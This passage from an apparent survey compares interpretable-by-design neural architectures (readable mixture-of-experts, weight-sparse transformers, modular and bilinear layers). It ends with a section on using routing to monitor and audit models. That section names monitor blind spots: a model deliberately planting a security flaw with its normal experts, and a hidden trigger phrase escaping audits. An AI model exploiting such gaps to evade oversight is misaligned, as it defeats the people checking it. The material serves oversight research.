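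A dense model with only 12 neurons per layer, the same number that the MoEs use on each token, reached 34.49, in the middle of the five layouts' range. Having 1,024 experts to choose from therefore gave almost no improvement over 12 fixed neurons. A dense model with as many total parameters as the MoE reached 29.36, using about 93 times as much feed-forward computation. The five layouts may have scored alike because none of them benefited much from the experts. If so, their similar scores are little evidence that developers could choose a readable router without hurting performance in models whose experts matter more.

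### Giving each expert its own place to write

Stevens, Myers and Constantine advised programmers to split up shared memory so that fewer modules use each part of it. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with the residual stream. Each layer of the model has 768 experts, one for each entry in the stream, and 38 of them run on each token. Every expert reads the whole stream but can write only to its own entry.

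They trained it on 10 billion tokens of science and code, alongside a dense model with the same active computation and a standard MoE. To measure readability, a language model described each entry of a layer's output from the 20 passages where it was most active, then rated how well the description fitted 20 more. Some descriptions are vague enough to fit anything, so the researchers also rated descriptions taken from other entries and calculated

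specificity = (r − q) / (1 − q)

where r is the rating for the right description and q is the rating for a borrowed one. The correction changes the order of the models:

| Model | Right description | Borrowed description | Specificity | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 | 2.452 |
| Standard MoE | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 | 2.220 |
| Wide experts | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 | 2.417 |

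Without the correction, the standard MoE would seem the most readable. An SAE trained on the dense model's layer outputs had a specificity of 0.489, so the new model's own entries were about as readable as the SAE's latents. When the researchers rotated the new model's outputs, which mixes the entries but keeps the information, specificity fell to 0.384. Rotation barely changed specificity in the dense model and the standard MoE, so their individual entries were no more meaningful than arbitrary directions.

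The measurement is careful, but it favors the new design. A standard MoE is not designed to make single entries of its output meaningful, and its experts might score better if the test examined one expert at a time. The test also used the passages with the strongest activations.

The wide experts improved on the dense model much less than a standard MoE did. The standard MoE lowered the loss by 0.232, while the wide experts lowered it by 0.035, about 15% as much. Some of the difference comes from the standard MoE's extra parameters (33% more) and computation (3.3% more).

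Readable entries also don't fully explain a prediction. On the prompt "A right angle is 90", the researchers found four entries in different layers, with labels such as "measurements and distances", that supported the next word. Switching off all four lowered the probability of "degrees" only from 71.5% to 67.0%. The separation also lasts for just one layer's update. The next layer's own 768 experts write to the same 768 entries and can use them for something else, so the stream remains shared memory.

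### Experts that adjust a shared computation

Factorised designs also create many experts from few parameters, but they don't build each expert from complete halves. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) stores the weights of all experts in a layer as a compact set of factors and can run thousands of experts at once. When 32 experts were added to an image model, one handled images of alligators, limousines and a quilt, but with 256, many handled a single kind of image. In language models of up to 100 million parameters, the only evidence that experts specialise is a set of examples.

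Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, used factorisation to replace layers of finished models. Their layer, called a Mixture of Decoders, computes

output = (Σ aₙcₙ) ∗ (Dᵀz)

where z is the layer's neurons, D is one shared matrix, aₙ is the router's weight for expert n, and ∗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The only parameters that belong to expert n, apart from its router vector, are the 768 numbers in cₙ (for GPT-2). A layer with 21,490 experts stores about 19 million numbers for D and all the cₙ, where separate matrices would need 51 billion.

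They trained such layers to imitate the originals in four models with up to 3 billion parameters. The replacements were more accurate than transcoders (wide, sparse layers trained for the same purpose) at the same sparsity, and did about as well on tests of probing and steering. Because the new layer can replace the old one, Rudin's objection to explanations by imitation only partly applies. A person would be reading the model that runs, although it differs slightly from the original.

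The formula also limits what anyone can learn from a Mixture of Decoders expert. Every expert starts from the same vector, Dᵀz, and only rescales its entries. The neurons in z are as dense as before. Someone who correctly identifies that an expert runs on legal text would still have to interpret a polysemantic shared layer to know what the expert computes.

### Meanings stored in combinations

*Interpretable by Construction*, a status report on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to build on PEER and Monet with experts that resemble SAE latents. Groups of these experts specialise without supervision in areas such as code, biomedical text and academic citations. The report doesn't describe failed experiments, but its author acknowledges that individual experts are not yet monosemantic, that a topic label doesn't explain what an expert computes, and that the largest runs used models with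 fewer than a billion parameters and lasted under a day.

A comment on the post raises a more basic difficulty. If two experts can run together, a model could use the first alone for "dog", the second alone for "cat", and both together for "bird". Each expert would seem to have one meaning, and someone reading them separately would interpret "bird" as "dog" and "cat". Training for accurate prediction encourages such combinations because they let the same number of experts represent more concepts. The post's author, whose model runs up to 12 experts per layer, proposed checking whether pairs of experts run together more often than they would by chance. That would reveal some of these combinations, but experts for related concepts also run together, so someone would have to check whether each pair has a meaning of its own.

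The same problem could affect every design in this section that runs several experts or neurons at once. Tests that label them one at a time would mostly miss it.

### Comparing the costs

| Design | Largest model | Cost in quality | Main evidence of readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | 4.1 billion | 0.9 to 1.7 points below a dense model | Removal tests, examples |
| MoE-X | 555 million active | Little or none against a standard MoE | Chess facts, automatic labels |
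| Rank-one experts | 84 million | Perplexity of 33.9 at best, against 29.4 for a dense model with equal total parameters | Word lists, steering |
| Wide experts | 274 million | Loss of 2.417, against 2.220 for a standard MoE | Specificity of descriptions |
| Mixture of Decoders | 3 billion | Some error in imitating the original layers | Probing, steering |

The costs in the table can't be compared directly, because each team chose its own baseline. A developer who already uses MoEs would want a comparison with a standard MoE, which is missing for Monet. Each team also chose its own measure of readability, though Yang and colleagues took their chess measures from earlier work on SAEs. Theirs is the only one of these studies that tests several readable designs the same way. Monet did well on its own removal tests but badly on Yang and colleagues' test. The two results are compatible, since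 an expert can be removable without being readable, but they show how much a design's ranking depends on the measure.

None of these studies tests a readable design at the scale of leading deployed models. Kimi K3 has nearly 700 times as many parameters as the largest Monet. Ordinary experts have been studied in larger models than the readable designs have, with Herbst and colleagues labelling experts in a 30-billion-parameter model. The most useful next experiment would probably be to train a standard MoE, Monet, MoE-X and wide experts on the same data at several billion parameters, and have researchers who designed none of them run the same tests on all four.

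## Do sparse weights or simpler gates make a network's circuits readable?

Readable experts still have dense connections inside them, so tracing a computation through one means following thousands of weights. To make the connections easier to follow, researchers have tried removing almost all of them, penalising the long ones, and simplifying the function that combines them.

### Training with almost every weight at zero

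In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models in which as few as one weight in a thousand is non-zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They started from a dense model and tightened this limit over the first half of training. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be non-zero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many entries of the residual stream, which should reduce superposition.

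Most of the models have eight layers and a stream width of 2,048, and all of them learned from Python code. To study them, the researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task:

1. Every node gets a switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads or writes one entry of the stream.
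2. A node that is off stays at its average activation over the training data, so it carries no information about the current input.
3. An optimiser adjusts the switches, but not the weights, to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes that are on.
4. The search ends with a small set of nodes whose loss on the task is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

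The circuit consists of the remaining nodes and the edges (non-zero weights) between them. When a sparse and a dense model predicted code equally well overall, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

A small circuit that can do a task may not be the one the model uses. Gao and colleagues therefore also ablated only the circuit. Performance on the tasks fell severely, so the rest of the model apparently had no working duplicate of it.

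### How one circuit closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It uses two neurons in the first feed-forward layer and one attention head in a later layer. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each token so far, then copies values mostly from the tokens whose keys match best.

One of the two neurons detects quotation marks. It is positive on an opening double quote and on an opening single quote, and the head uses it as the key. The other neuron is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one, and the head uses it as the value. The query is constant. With made-up numbers, a query of 5 and the text `print("hello`, the head computes:

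| Token | Key: is it a quote? | Value: which kind? | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| print | 0 | 0 | 0.007 |
| (" | 1 | 1 | 0.987 |
| hello | 0 | 0 | 0.007 |

The head writes 0.987 × 1, or about 0.99, to the stream, which raises the probability of a closing double quote. If the string had opened with a single quote, the head would write −0.99 and the model would close it with a single quote.

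This circuit is about as easy to read as any part of a neural network, and the description fully explains how the pruned model does the task. But the two neurons and the head's key and value have 41 edges in all, so 32 of them serve other purposes. Some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things in the training data.

Another circuit gives better evidence that such descriptions can be right, because it correctly predicted some of the model's mistakes. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Over 20 tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 0.05 and two give 0.1. Over 40 tokens, two open brackets give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The model did make this mistake, and lengthening the context also misled dense models of similar ability. An unmatched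 bracket in a comment before a flat list misled the model too, as the circuit implied.

Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Even among these, the bracket circuit was much more tangled than the one for quotes. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts that the description leaves out have another 1,217. They thought the bracket circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task.

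### What the sparsity costs

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Much of the difference arises because graphics chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights don't form such blocks. On one common chip, the H100, the circuits that multiply blocks do about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip does about 60 trillion. Better software could help, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones.

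The other limit is scale. The researchers couldn't go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights and keep the circuits readable, although for a fixed number of non-zero weights, a wider model was both more capable and easier to interpret. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still listed both the scale limit and the cost as open problems. In the forum comment *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers calls having to pretrain a new model a downside that they accepted because it makes the circuits so clean.

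Limiting the number of active neurons takes fewer resources than limiting the number of weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons per layer, keeping only the eight strongest active on each token. Automatic labels predicted when its neurons were active with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss but an eighth of the width, and 67% for a dense model with the same width. Guessing gives 50%. The researchers estimated from 35 models of different widths that cutting the active neurons from 64 to eight requires about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss constant. That is a modest increase, but the estimate comes from one family of tiny models, and each neuron still has dense weights.

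### Are the small circuits real?

The main criticism of the OpenAI study concerns its pruning method. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, though the difference was clear on two tasks and weaker on a third. Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a clause about a male name and "when" after one about a female name. There was no reason to expect the model to have learned this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The corresponding real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes.

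So a pruned circuit can do something that the complete model doesn't do. Drori found the same problem in circuits for real tasks. One head attends strongly to the name in the sentence in the complete model, but equally to every token after pruning. The pruned circuit works only because the remaining values are close to zero except on names. Some nodes also changed meaning. One was positive on male names in the complete model and negative on female names after pruning.

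Another test used sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", where the next word should be "her". The sentences used for pruning always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by picking the pronoun that doesn't fit the second name. On sentences with two names of the same gender, the complete model was right 81% of the time. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that were almost always wrong on these sentences, and would have badly misled anyone who used them to predict the model's behaviour.

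Drori set the missing nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages, which may be more faithful. With averages, however, choosing "he" or "she" took about 100 nodes, far more than Drori had hoped. Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, not necessarily the sparse training. A reader commenting on the post suggests a stricter test in which random or deliberately awkward subsets of the other nodes are ablated, instead of all of them at once. A faithful circuit should keep working whichever of them are missing. The comparison of circuit sizes would then have to be repeated, because the factor of 16 depends on the pruning method.

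Dense models may also be less tangled than the comparison suggests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that the ordinary neurons of language models give circuits as sparse as those built from SAE latents. The commenter on Drori's post suspected that recent work on neurons has the same problem with ablation, but hadn't checked.

### Reading one weight at a time

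Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, start from a single weight in a feed-forward layer, whereas pruning starts from a chosen task. They examine when the weight matters across the full range of training text. They set it to zero, find the tokens where the model's predictions change most, and give these to a language model, which writes up to 100 candidate descriptions as short Python functions. One such function returns true when the token is "import" or "from".

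They check each description by switching the weight on for only some of the tokens. Recovery measures how much of the weight's effect returns when it is active only where the description is true:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight partly active − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

The other check, called inverse, uses the same formula with the weight active only where the description is false. Suppose the normal loss is 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. If the loss is 2.001 with the weight active only where the description is true, recovery is 0.9. If the loss is 2.009 with the weight active only where the description is false, inverse is 0.1. A description counts as good if its recovery is at least 0.75, its inverse is at most 0.25, and it is true on no more than half of all tokens. Without the inverse check and the limit on tokens, a description that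 is true almost everywhere would pass easily.

The table shows the share of non-zero weights that passed. The last column is the strictest because it requires a reliably high average over ten samples of new text.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten samples of new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (code) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
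| Drori's dense model (stories) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which is higher than the figures in the last column. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training text. The sparse model did about six times better. Part of the gap may come from measurement, since single weights in dense models usually have tiny effects that are hard to distinguish from noise. But sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size, and about a quarter of their most influential weights passed the strictest test.

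These results don't depend on pruning, so Drori's criticism doesn't apply to them. But they are more modest than the circuits suggested, because at least 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model have no reliable description. The share of weights that can be described could be higher than this implies, since the Python functions mostly look at one token or its neighbours and can't express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". However, a description only covers when a weight matters, not what it does.

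Examining single weights can also correct a neuron's label. One neuron in OpenAI's model is active mainly on numbers, so "detects digits" would be a natural label. According to their descriptions, its nine non-zero input weights differ largely in the length of number they handle, with separate weights for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

### Bridges to dense models

Since nobody is likely to deploy a model that costs 100 times as much to run, Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense model. Before every attention and feed-forward layer, they added a pair of bridges, one to convert the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and one to convert them back. Training rewards accurate conversion. It also runs mixtures of the two models, switching from one to the other partway through, and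 rewards the sparse model when the mixture predicts the same text as the dense model.

If the translation is good, a change to a readable node in the sparse model should have the same effect when translated to the dense one. The researchers changed the quote-type node from double to single and translated the change. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar change to a node that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

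These two tests are encouraging, but they show only that a direction in the dense model can be used to steer it, not that the dense model computes the quote type as the sparse model does. Gao and colleagues point out that each bridge is effectively an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's stream. The dense model is therefore being interpreted through an imitation rather than by design, and Rudin's objection to imitations applies again. As a more practical step, Gao and colleagues suggest building a bridged model for one narrow but important behaviour, such as deception.

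Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a second model. They approximate a dense weight matrix W by the product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A, with the matching row of B, forms a path that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. All 48 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 Small were replaced in this way. After some fine-tuning, the model reached a loss of 3.44, using 21 million tokens of text for the whole process. A weight-sparse model with the same number of non-zero weights, trained from scratch, needed 2.9 billion tokens to reach 3.45. The method also worked on a single matrix in a 27-billion-parameter model, much larger than any weight-sparse model so far.

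In the same comparison, the model trained from scratch failed the necessity test on two of four tasks. Ablating its circuits had almost no effect on its score or even raised it. This model was much less sparse than OpenAI's. About a third of its weights were non-zero, compared with one in a hundred or a thousand, and its activations weren't sparse. Its failures are therefore better evidence that moderate sparsity isn't enough than that OpenAI's extreme sparsity fails.

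### Penalising long connections

A milder method leaves all connections possible but makes some more expensive. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, give every neuron a position on a plane and add a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = λ Σ d × |w|

Here w is a weight, d is the distance between the two neurons it connects, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight of 0.5 between neurons 0.2 apart adds 0.1λ to the penalty, and the same weight between neurons 2 apart adds λ. The method is called brain-inspired modular training because long connections in a brain use energy and space. From time to time, it also swaps the positions of two neurons in a layer if this lowers the penalty. Swapping doesn't change what the network computes, but it helps when neurons that need to be connected started far apart.

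In a network with two outputs that depend on different inputs, the method produced two separate groups of neurons, visible in a diagram of the weights. The activity-dependent noise of Qian and colleagues has a similar effect without assigning positions to neurons. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell only slightly, from 98.5% to 98.0%, but the error on one mathematical formula rose about tenfold.

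Modules that look separate can still depend on one another. Liu and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers modulo 59, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 59. The network formed three clearly separate modules, but removing any one of them lowered accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. The researchers concluded that the three modules vote on the answer. Describing one module alone would therefore not explain how the network adds.

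*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) applied the method to reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The agents moved through small grids to reach a goal, sometimes avoiding obstacles. Each network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons, which the penalty divided into one module for each axis of movement. An algorithm found these modules from the weights and the neurons' activity.

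The researchers disabled a module by replacing all its weights with −50. In a three-dimensional grid, this cut forward and backward moves by 83%. In another network, disabling the vertical module cut up and down moves by 95%. Some of this effect probably follows from the wiring, because making a module's weights very negative suppresses the moves whose outputs it includes, whatever it had computed before. But the grids with obstacles do provide good evidence that the modules are independent. With a module disabled, the agents succeeded less often but didn't make proportionally more fatal moves, so the remaining modules could apparently still make sensible decisions.

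The penalty made training 17% slower. At the strength where modules first appeared, it also lowered the agents' success by about 12% in the two obstacle tasks and by 1% in the third. The networks ended up with about a tenth of their parameters or fewer. In the video game Pong, the simplified network had only one module, but its diagram showed that the agent relied on the opponent's position, so it would play badly against an opponent who moved differently. The researchers removed that input and retrained the agent with little loss in performance.

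This network is easier to read than a language model because moving left and moving up are naturally separate tasks and 64 hidden neurons fit in one picture. Liu and colleagues extended their method to a two-layer transformer, but only for a simple regression problem.

### What a gate does

Most current language models already contain parts that seem to switch neurons on and off. In a gated feed-forward layer, every neuron has two input vectors instead of one. For neuron i,

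hᵢ = (wᵢ · x) × Swish(vᵢ · x)

The first factor is a signal and the second is a gate. Swish, also called SiLU, multiplies a number z by 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so it leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. A third matrix then writes the results to the residual stream. Engineers call this layer SwiGLU, and OLMoE's experts, which have three matrices each, have the same general form.

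A two-neuron layer shows what the gate can and can't do. In this example, the stream vector is x = (2, −1). Neuron 1 has w = (1, 1), v = (1, 0) and output direction (1, 0). Neuron 2 has w = (1, −1), v = (0, 1) and output direction (1, 1).

| Neuron | Signal | Gate before Swish | Gate after Swish | Product | Written to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.76 | 1.76 | (1.76, 0) |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | −0.27 | −0.81 | (−0.81, −0.81) |

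The layer adds (0.95, −0.81) to the stream. Neuron 2's nominally closed gate shrinks the signal and reverses its sign, and the neuron's remaining output cancels nearly half of what neuron 1 wrote to the first entry. Even a gate of exactly zero would remove neuron 2's contribution only for this token. Both neurons still read the whole stream and can write to the same entries, so a gate controls how much a neuron contributes but doesn't separate it, or any group of neurons, from the rest. By contrast, a zero from a router switches off a whole block at once.

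### Removing the function from the gate

The Swish function also makes the weights hard to analyse, because the effect of one input on the output depends on how far open the gate is, which depends on all the other inputs. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, simply leave it out:

hᵢ = (wᵢ · x) × (vᵢ · x)

This is a bilinear layer. Every output is now a sum of products of two inputs, with fixed coefficients. In the example, the first entry of the output is

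(x₁ + x₂)x₁ + (x₁ − x₂)x₂ = x₁² + 2x₁x₂ − x₂²

This formula holds for every input, and anyone can read from it that the two inputs reinforce each other when they have the same sign. In a real layer, each output has millions of such coefficients, so Pearce and colleagues arrange them in a symmetric matrix and split it into eigenvectors, which are directions that contribute to the output without interacting. For the example, this gives

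output = 1.41a² − 1.41b², with a = 0.92x₁ + 0.38x₂ and b = 0.92x₂ − 0.38x₁

If only a few directions have large coefficients, a person can ignore the rest. The decomposition is exact and needs no data, unlike a sparse autoencoder.

The method worked well on images. In a model that recognises handwritten digits, only a small fraction of the 512 directions for each digit mattered, and the main ones looked like strokes. For the digit 5, two of them detected the horizontal stroke at the top, in different positions. The researchers also recovered the labelling rule from an interpretability challenge, in which a classifier labels each image by its similarity to one hidden target image. Earlier work needed the training data and a hint to find the rule, but it studied a different architecture, on which the new method doesn't work.

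There is less evidence from language models. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, Pearce and colleagues found a circuit for negation. One of its output features activates strongly only when a word such as "not" coincides with features that promote negative words, and it then promotes positive words instead. An approximation using only two directions had a correlation of 0.66 with this feature's actual activation. The researchers say they cherry-picked the example, but in models of up to 16 layers, two-direction approximations of most other output features had correlations above 0.75.

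They needed SAEs to find those features. In a deep model, someone has to choose which output direction to decompose, and the method doesn't supply meaningful directions. The eigenvectors must also be orthogonal, but the model's own features need not be, so the eigenvectors may be polysemantic.

Bilinear layers perform almost as well as gated ones. Pearce and colleagues found that they reached the same loss in the same training time, and a marginally higher loss on the same amount of data. The forum post *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* reports that a 500-million-parameter model, which also replaced the usual attention with a simpler form, needed about 4% more data to match a standard one. Because of several caveats, the post's estimate ranges from 15% worse to 10% better. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) also describes bilinear transformers as performing comparably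 to standard ones. But *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out that deployed models still use gated layers, so anyone who wants a bilinear model has to train it from scratch.

### Readable connections or separate parts

Sparse weights and routing simplify a network in different ways. In the earlier example, dividing 100 parts into ten groups with narrow interfaces left 495 pairs to check instead of 4,950. If each part connects to only ten others, without any grouping, there are 500 connections, so sparse wiring reduces the checking almost as much. But without groups, there is no boundary at which to stop tracing connections. Each part has ten neighbours, and each of those can have nine more, so two steps may reach the whole system.

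In a weight-sparse transformer, a person can follow any single edge and often say what it carries, but nothing in the architecture marks where the quote circuit ends. The pruning method sets that boundary, but it needs a task to start from and can put the boundary in the wrong place. Deleting the circuit is also unsafe, because most of its nodes' edges belong to something else.

An MoE has the opposite problem, because its developers set the boundaries between experts before training but leave the weights inside each expert dense. Bilinear layers would make those weights easier to analyse with little loss in performance, but they wouldn't remove connections or divide the network into parts.

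Gao and colleagues hope to combine the approaches by building weight-sparse MoE models, partly to save computation. They also expect that if each input uses only some of the experts, a model could keep more non-zero weights before its circuits start to interfere. Such a model would have boundaries between experts and readable connections within each one, but the experts would still share one residual stream.

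## What would a modular model give the people who oversee it?

People can oversee a model without understanding all of it. They mainly need to notice when it behaves strangely, audit it before release, and trace failures to their causes. Noticing strange behavior requires only a signal that changes when something is wrong, even if nobody knows what the experts compute. Auditing the model and tracing failures depend much more on knowing what the parts do.

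### Noticing unusual behaviour

Wang and colleagues, who built EMO, suggest using its subject-specific groups of experts to flag answers that need checking, though they didn't test the idea. For example, a developer should take a closer look if the model answers a maths question while strongly activating experts for creative writing or low-quality web pages.

Such an alarm requires routing to show what kind of task the model is doing. Avinash (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, tested this on OLMoE with 80 prompts, 20 each for code, mathematics, stories and factual questions. For each prompt, Avinash calculated every expert's share of the routing in its layer, giving 1,024 numbers (16 layers × 64 experts). A simple classifier given only these numbers identified the type of prompt 92.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This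 is encouraging for one small model, but prompts of the same type may also share wording, which could explain some of the accuracy. At that error rate, an alarm that went off whenever the classifier disagreed with a request's apparent subject would go off on about 750 of every 10,000 ordinary requests.

The alarm would also miss harmful answers that use the expected experts. For example, a model's code experts would be active whether or not it deliberately planted a security flaw in the program it was writing.

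*RouteScan* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tried to detect harmful requests directly. The researchers counted the processor threads each expert used while the model read a prompt, a number proportional to the tokens that expert received. A linear classifier turned these counts into a risk score. They tested it on four MoE models, each time with a collection of harmful prompts not used in training, and its AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.998. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

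The harmless prompts were copies of the harmful ones with the dangerous words replaced. The classifier therefore couldn't rely on sentence structure, but it may have relied on vocabulary, since routers often send a given word to the same experts regardless of context. Lv and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training, and the AUROC was at least 0.95. The harmless prompts in that test weren't written like jailbreaks, so the classifier may partly have recognised the jailbreak style.

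These results may not carry over to every MoE. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) found that Mixtral used mostly the same experts for benign and harmful prompts, although it tested only ten of each. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) suggests this is because Mixtral has only eight large experts per layer, so each has to handle varied material, while models with many small experts have some that they use more on harmful prompts. All four models in the *RouteScan* tests have smaller and more numerous experts than Mixtral.

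Routing might also show when a model faces questions it can't answer reliably. *Variational Routing* (Li and Wicker, 2026) trained a model on one set of science questions and tested whether its router could be used to detect questions from elsewhere, such as medicine or law. The first measure was router entropy, which is high when the router spreads its probabilities evenly over the experts. Modifying the router to estimate its own uncertainty worked better. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) combined routing with other internal signals to detect false answers in OLMoE and Gemma 4.

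| What the monitor looks for | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | Tokens per expert | 0.92 to 0.998 |
| Unfamiliar questions | Router entropy | 0.65 |
| Unfamiliar questions | Uncertainty from a modified router | 0.75 |
| False answers | Routing and other signals | 0.88 and 0.91 |
| False answers | An existing detector without routing | 0.85 and 0.90 |

The improvement in detecting false answers is small, and it may not come from routing, because the two detectors also differ in other ways. Individual routing signals were erratic. Router entropy had an AUROC of 0.57 on OLMoE and 0.33 on Gemma 4, so false answers on Gemma 4 tended to have more confident routing. Collecting and scoring all the signals made generation take about three times as long.

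Routing can also change for trivial reasons. When Li and Wicker added random noise to a model's inputs, the overlap between the experts it selected with and without noise fell from 0.94 at the lowest noise level to 0.53 at the highest. A monitor that treats any unusual routing as suspicious could easily flag changes like these.

Dense models also have internal signals that a monitor can use. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on internal activations can detect jailbreaks, including in Mamba, which isn't a transformer. So a monitor doesn't need a model with separate experts, and the useful comparison is between routing and the same model's other activations.

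### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that one request in 10,000 leads to bad behaviour, and that a monitor detects 95% of these cases and gives a false alarm on 1% of the others. This is what happens with a million requests:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad behaviour | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Normal behaviour | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 are real, or fewer than one in 100. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

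The *RouteScan* detector isn't close to that. At a fixed threshold, it classified between 85% and 98% of prompts correctly in tests on plain harmful prompts, and at best 99.5% in tests on jailbreaks. If it made errors equally often on harmful and harmless prompts, even the best result would mean about 5,000 false alarms per million requests. Ordinary requests might be easier to recognise as harmless than harmless prompts modelled on harmful ones, but nobody has reported the false alarm rate on real traffic.

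The monitor in the table could still be a useful filter, because someone who reviews only its alarms would read 1% of the requests and find 95% of the bad cases. A second monitor with the same error rates could check those alarms. If its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's, it would leave about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones. If both monitors reacted to the same words, the second would remove far fewer false alarms. A monitor that uses routing is therefore most useful if its mistakes differ from those of a monitor that reads the text. The published AUROCs don't measure that difference.

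### Auditing before release

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists auditing models for unsafe cognition as an open problem. One practical difficulty is the number of parts to inspect. The table compares two ways of auditing Qwen3-30B-A3B. One uses the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues, and the other trains an SAE like those of Zhuo and colleagues for each of the model's 48 layers. The last row assumes a person spends five minutes checking each label.

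| | Label the experts | Label the SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks to train | None | 48 |
| Text to run through the model | 2 million tokens | 3.2 billion tokens |
| Parts to label | 6,144 | About 48 million |
| Time to check the labels | 512 hours | 4 million hours |

One person could check the expert labels in about 13 working weeks, but checking the labels for the sparse autoencoder latents would take about 2,000 working years. An auditor could train much smaller autoencoders, but even those with 16,384 latents per layer would have 128 times as many latents as the model has experts.

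The experts take fewer resources to audit, mainly because each label covers far more. A label of at most 12 words has to describe an expert with millions of parameters. The most accurate descriptions so far, from *RouterInterp*, also need SAEs, so an auditor who wants them gives up much of this advantage.

An auditor can use the labels to decide where to look. If an expert's label mentions laboratory chemistry, the auditor can switch that expert off and see whether the model still answers dangerous chemistry questions. A high label score makes such a lead more reliable. But even the *RouterInterp* descriptions miss many of the passages on which an expert runs, and the auditor can't tell from the labels what happened in those passages.

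Labels are much weaker evidence that a dangerous behaviour is absent. Suppose a hidden phrase that makes a model misbehave occurs once in 10 million tokens of ordinary text. A sample of 2 million tokens has an 18% chance of containing it. Even then, the explainer would see the passage only if it were among the 40 on which the expert wrote most strongly. An auditor could therefore miss the behaviour even if every expert's label scored perfectly on the sampled text. SAEs have the same problem with behaviour that never appears in the sample.

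Modularity might save more work when a developer updates a model. If the update changes only a quarter of the experts, auditing just that quarter would be safe only if the rest still functioned as before. But the changed experts write to the shared residual stream, which alters the inputs to later experts, so an auditor would at least need to repeat some tests on the complete model.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

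Bandarkar and colleagues located facts by comparing languages in which a model answered correctly with languages in which it didn't. An investigator could adapt their method to a failure:

1. Collect versions of a request on which the model fails and similar versions on which it doesn't.
2. Find experts that get more weight in the failures, after subtracting each expert's average weight in that language.
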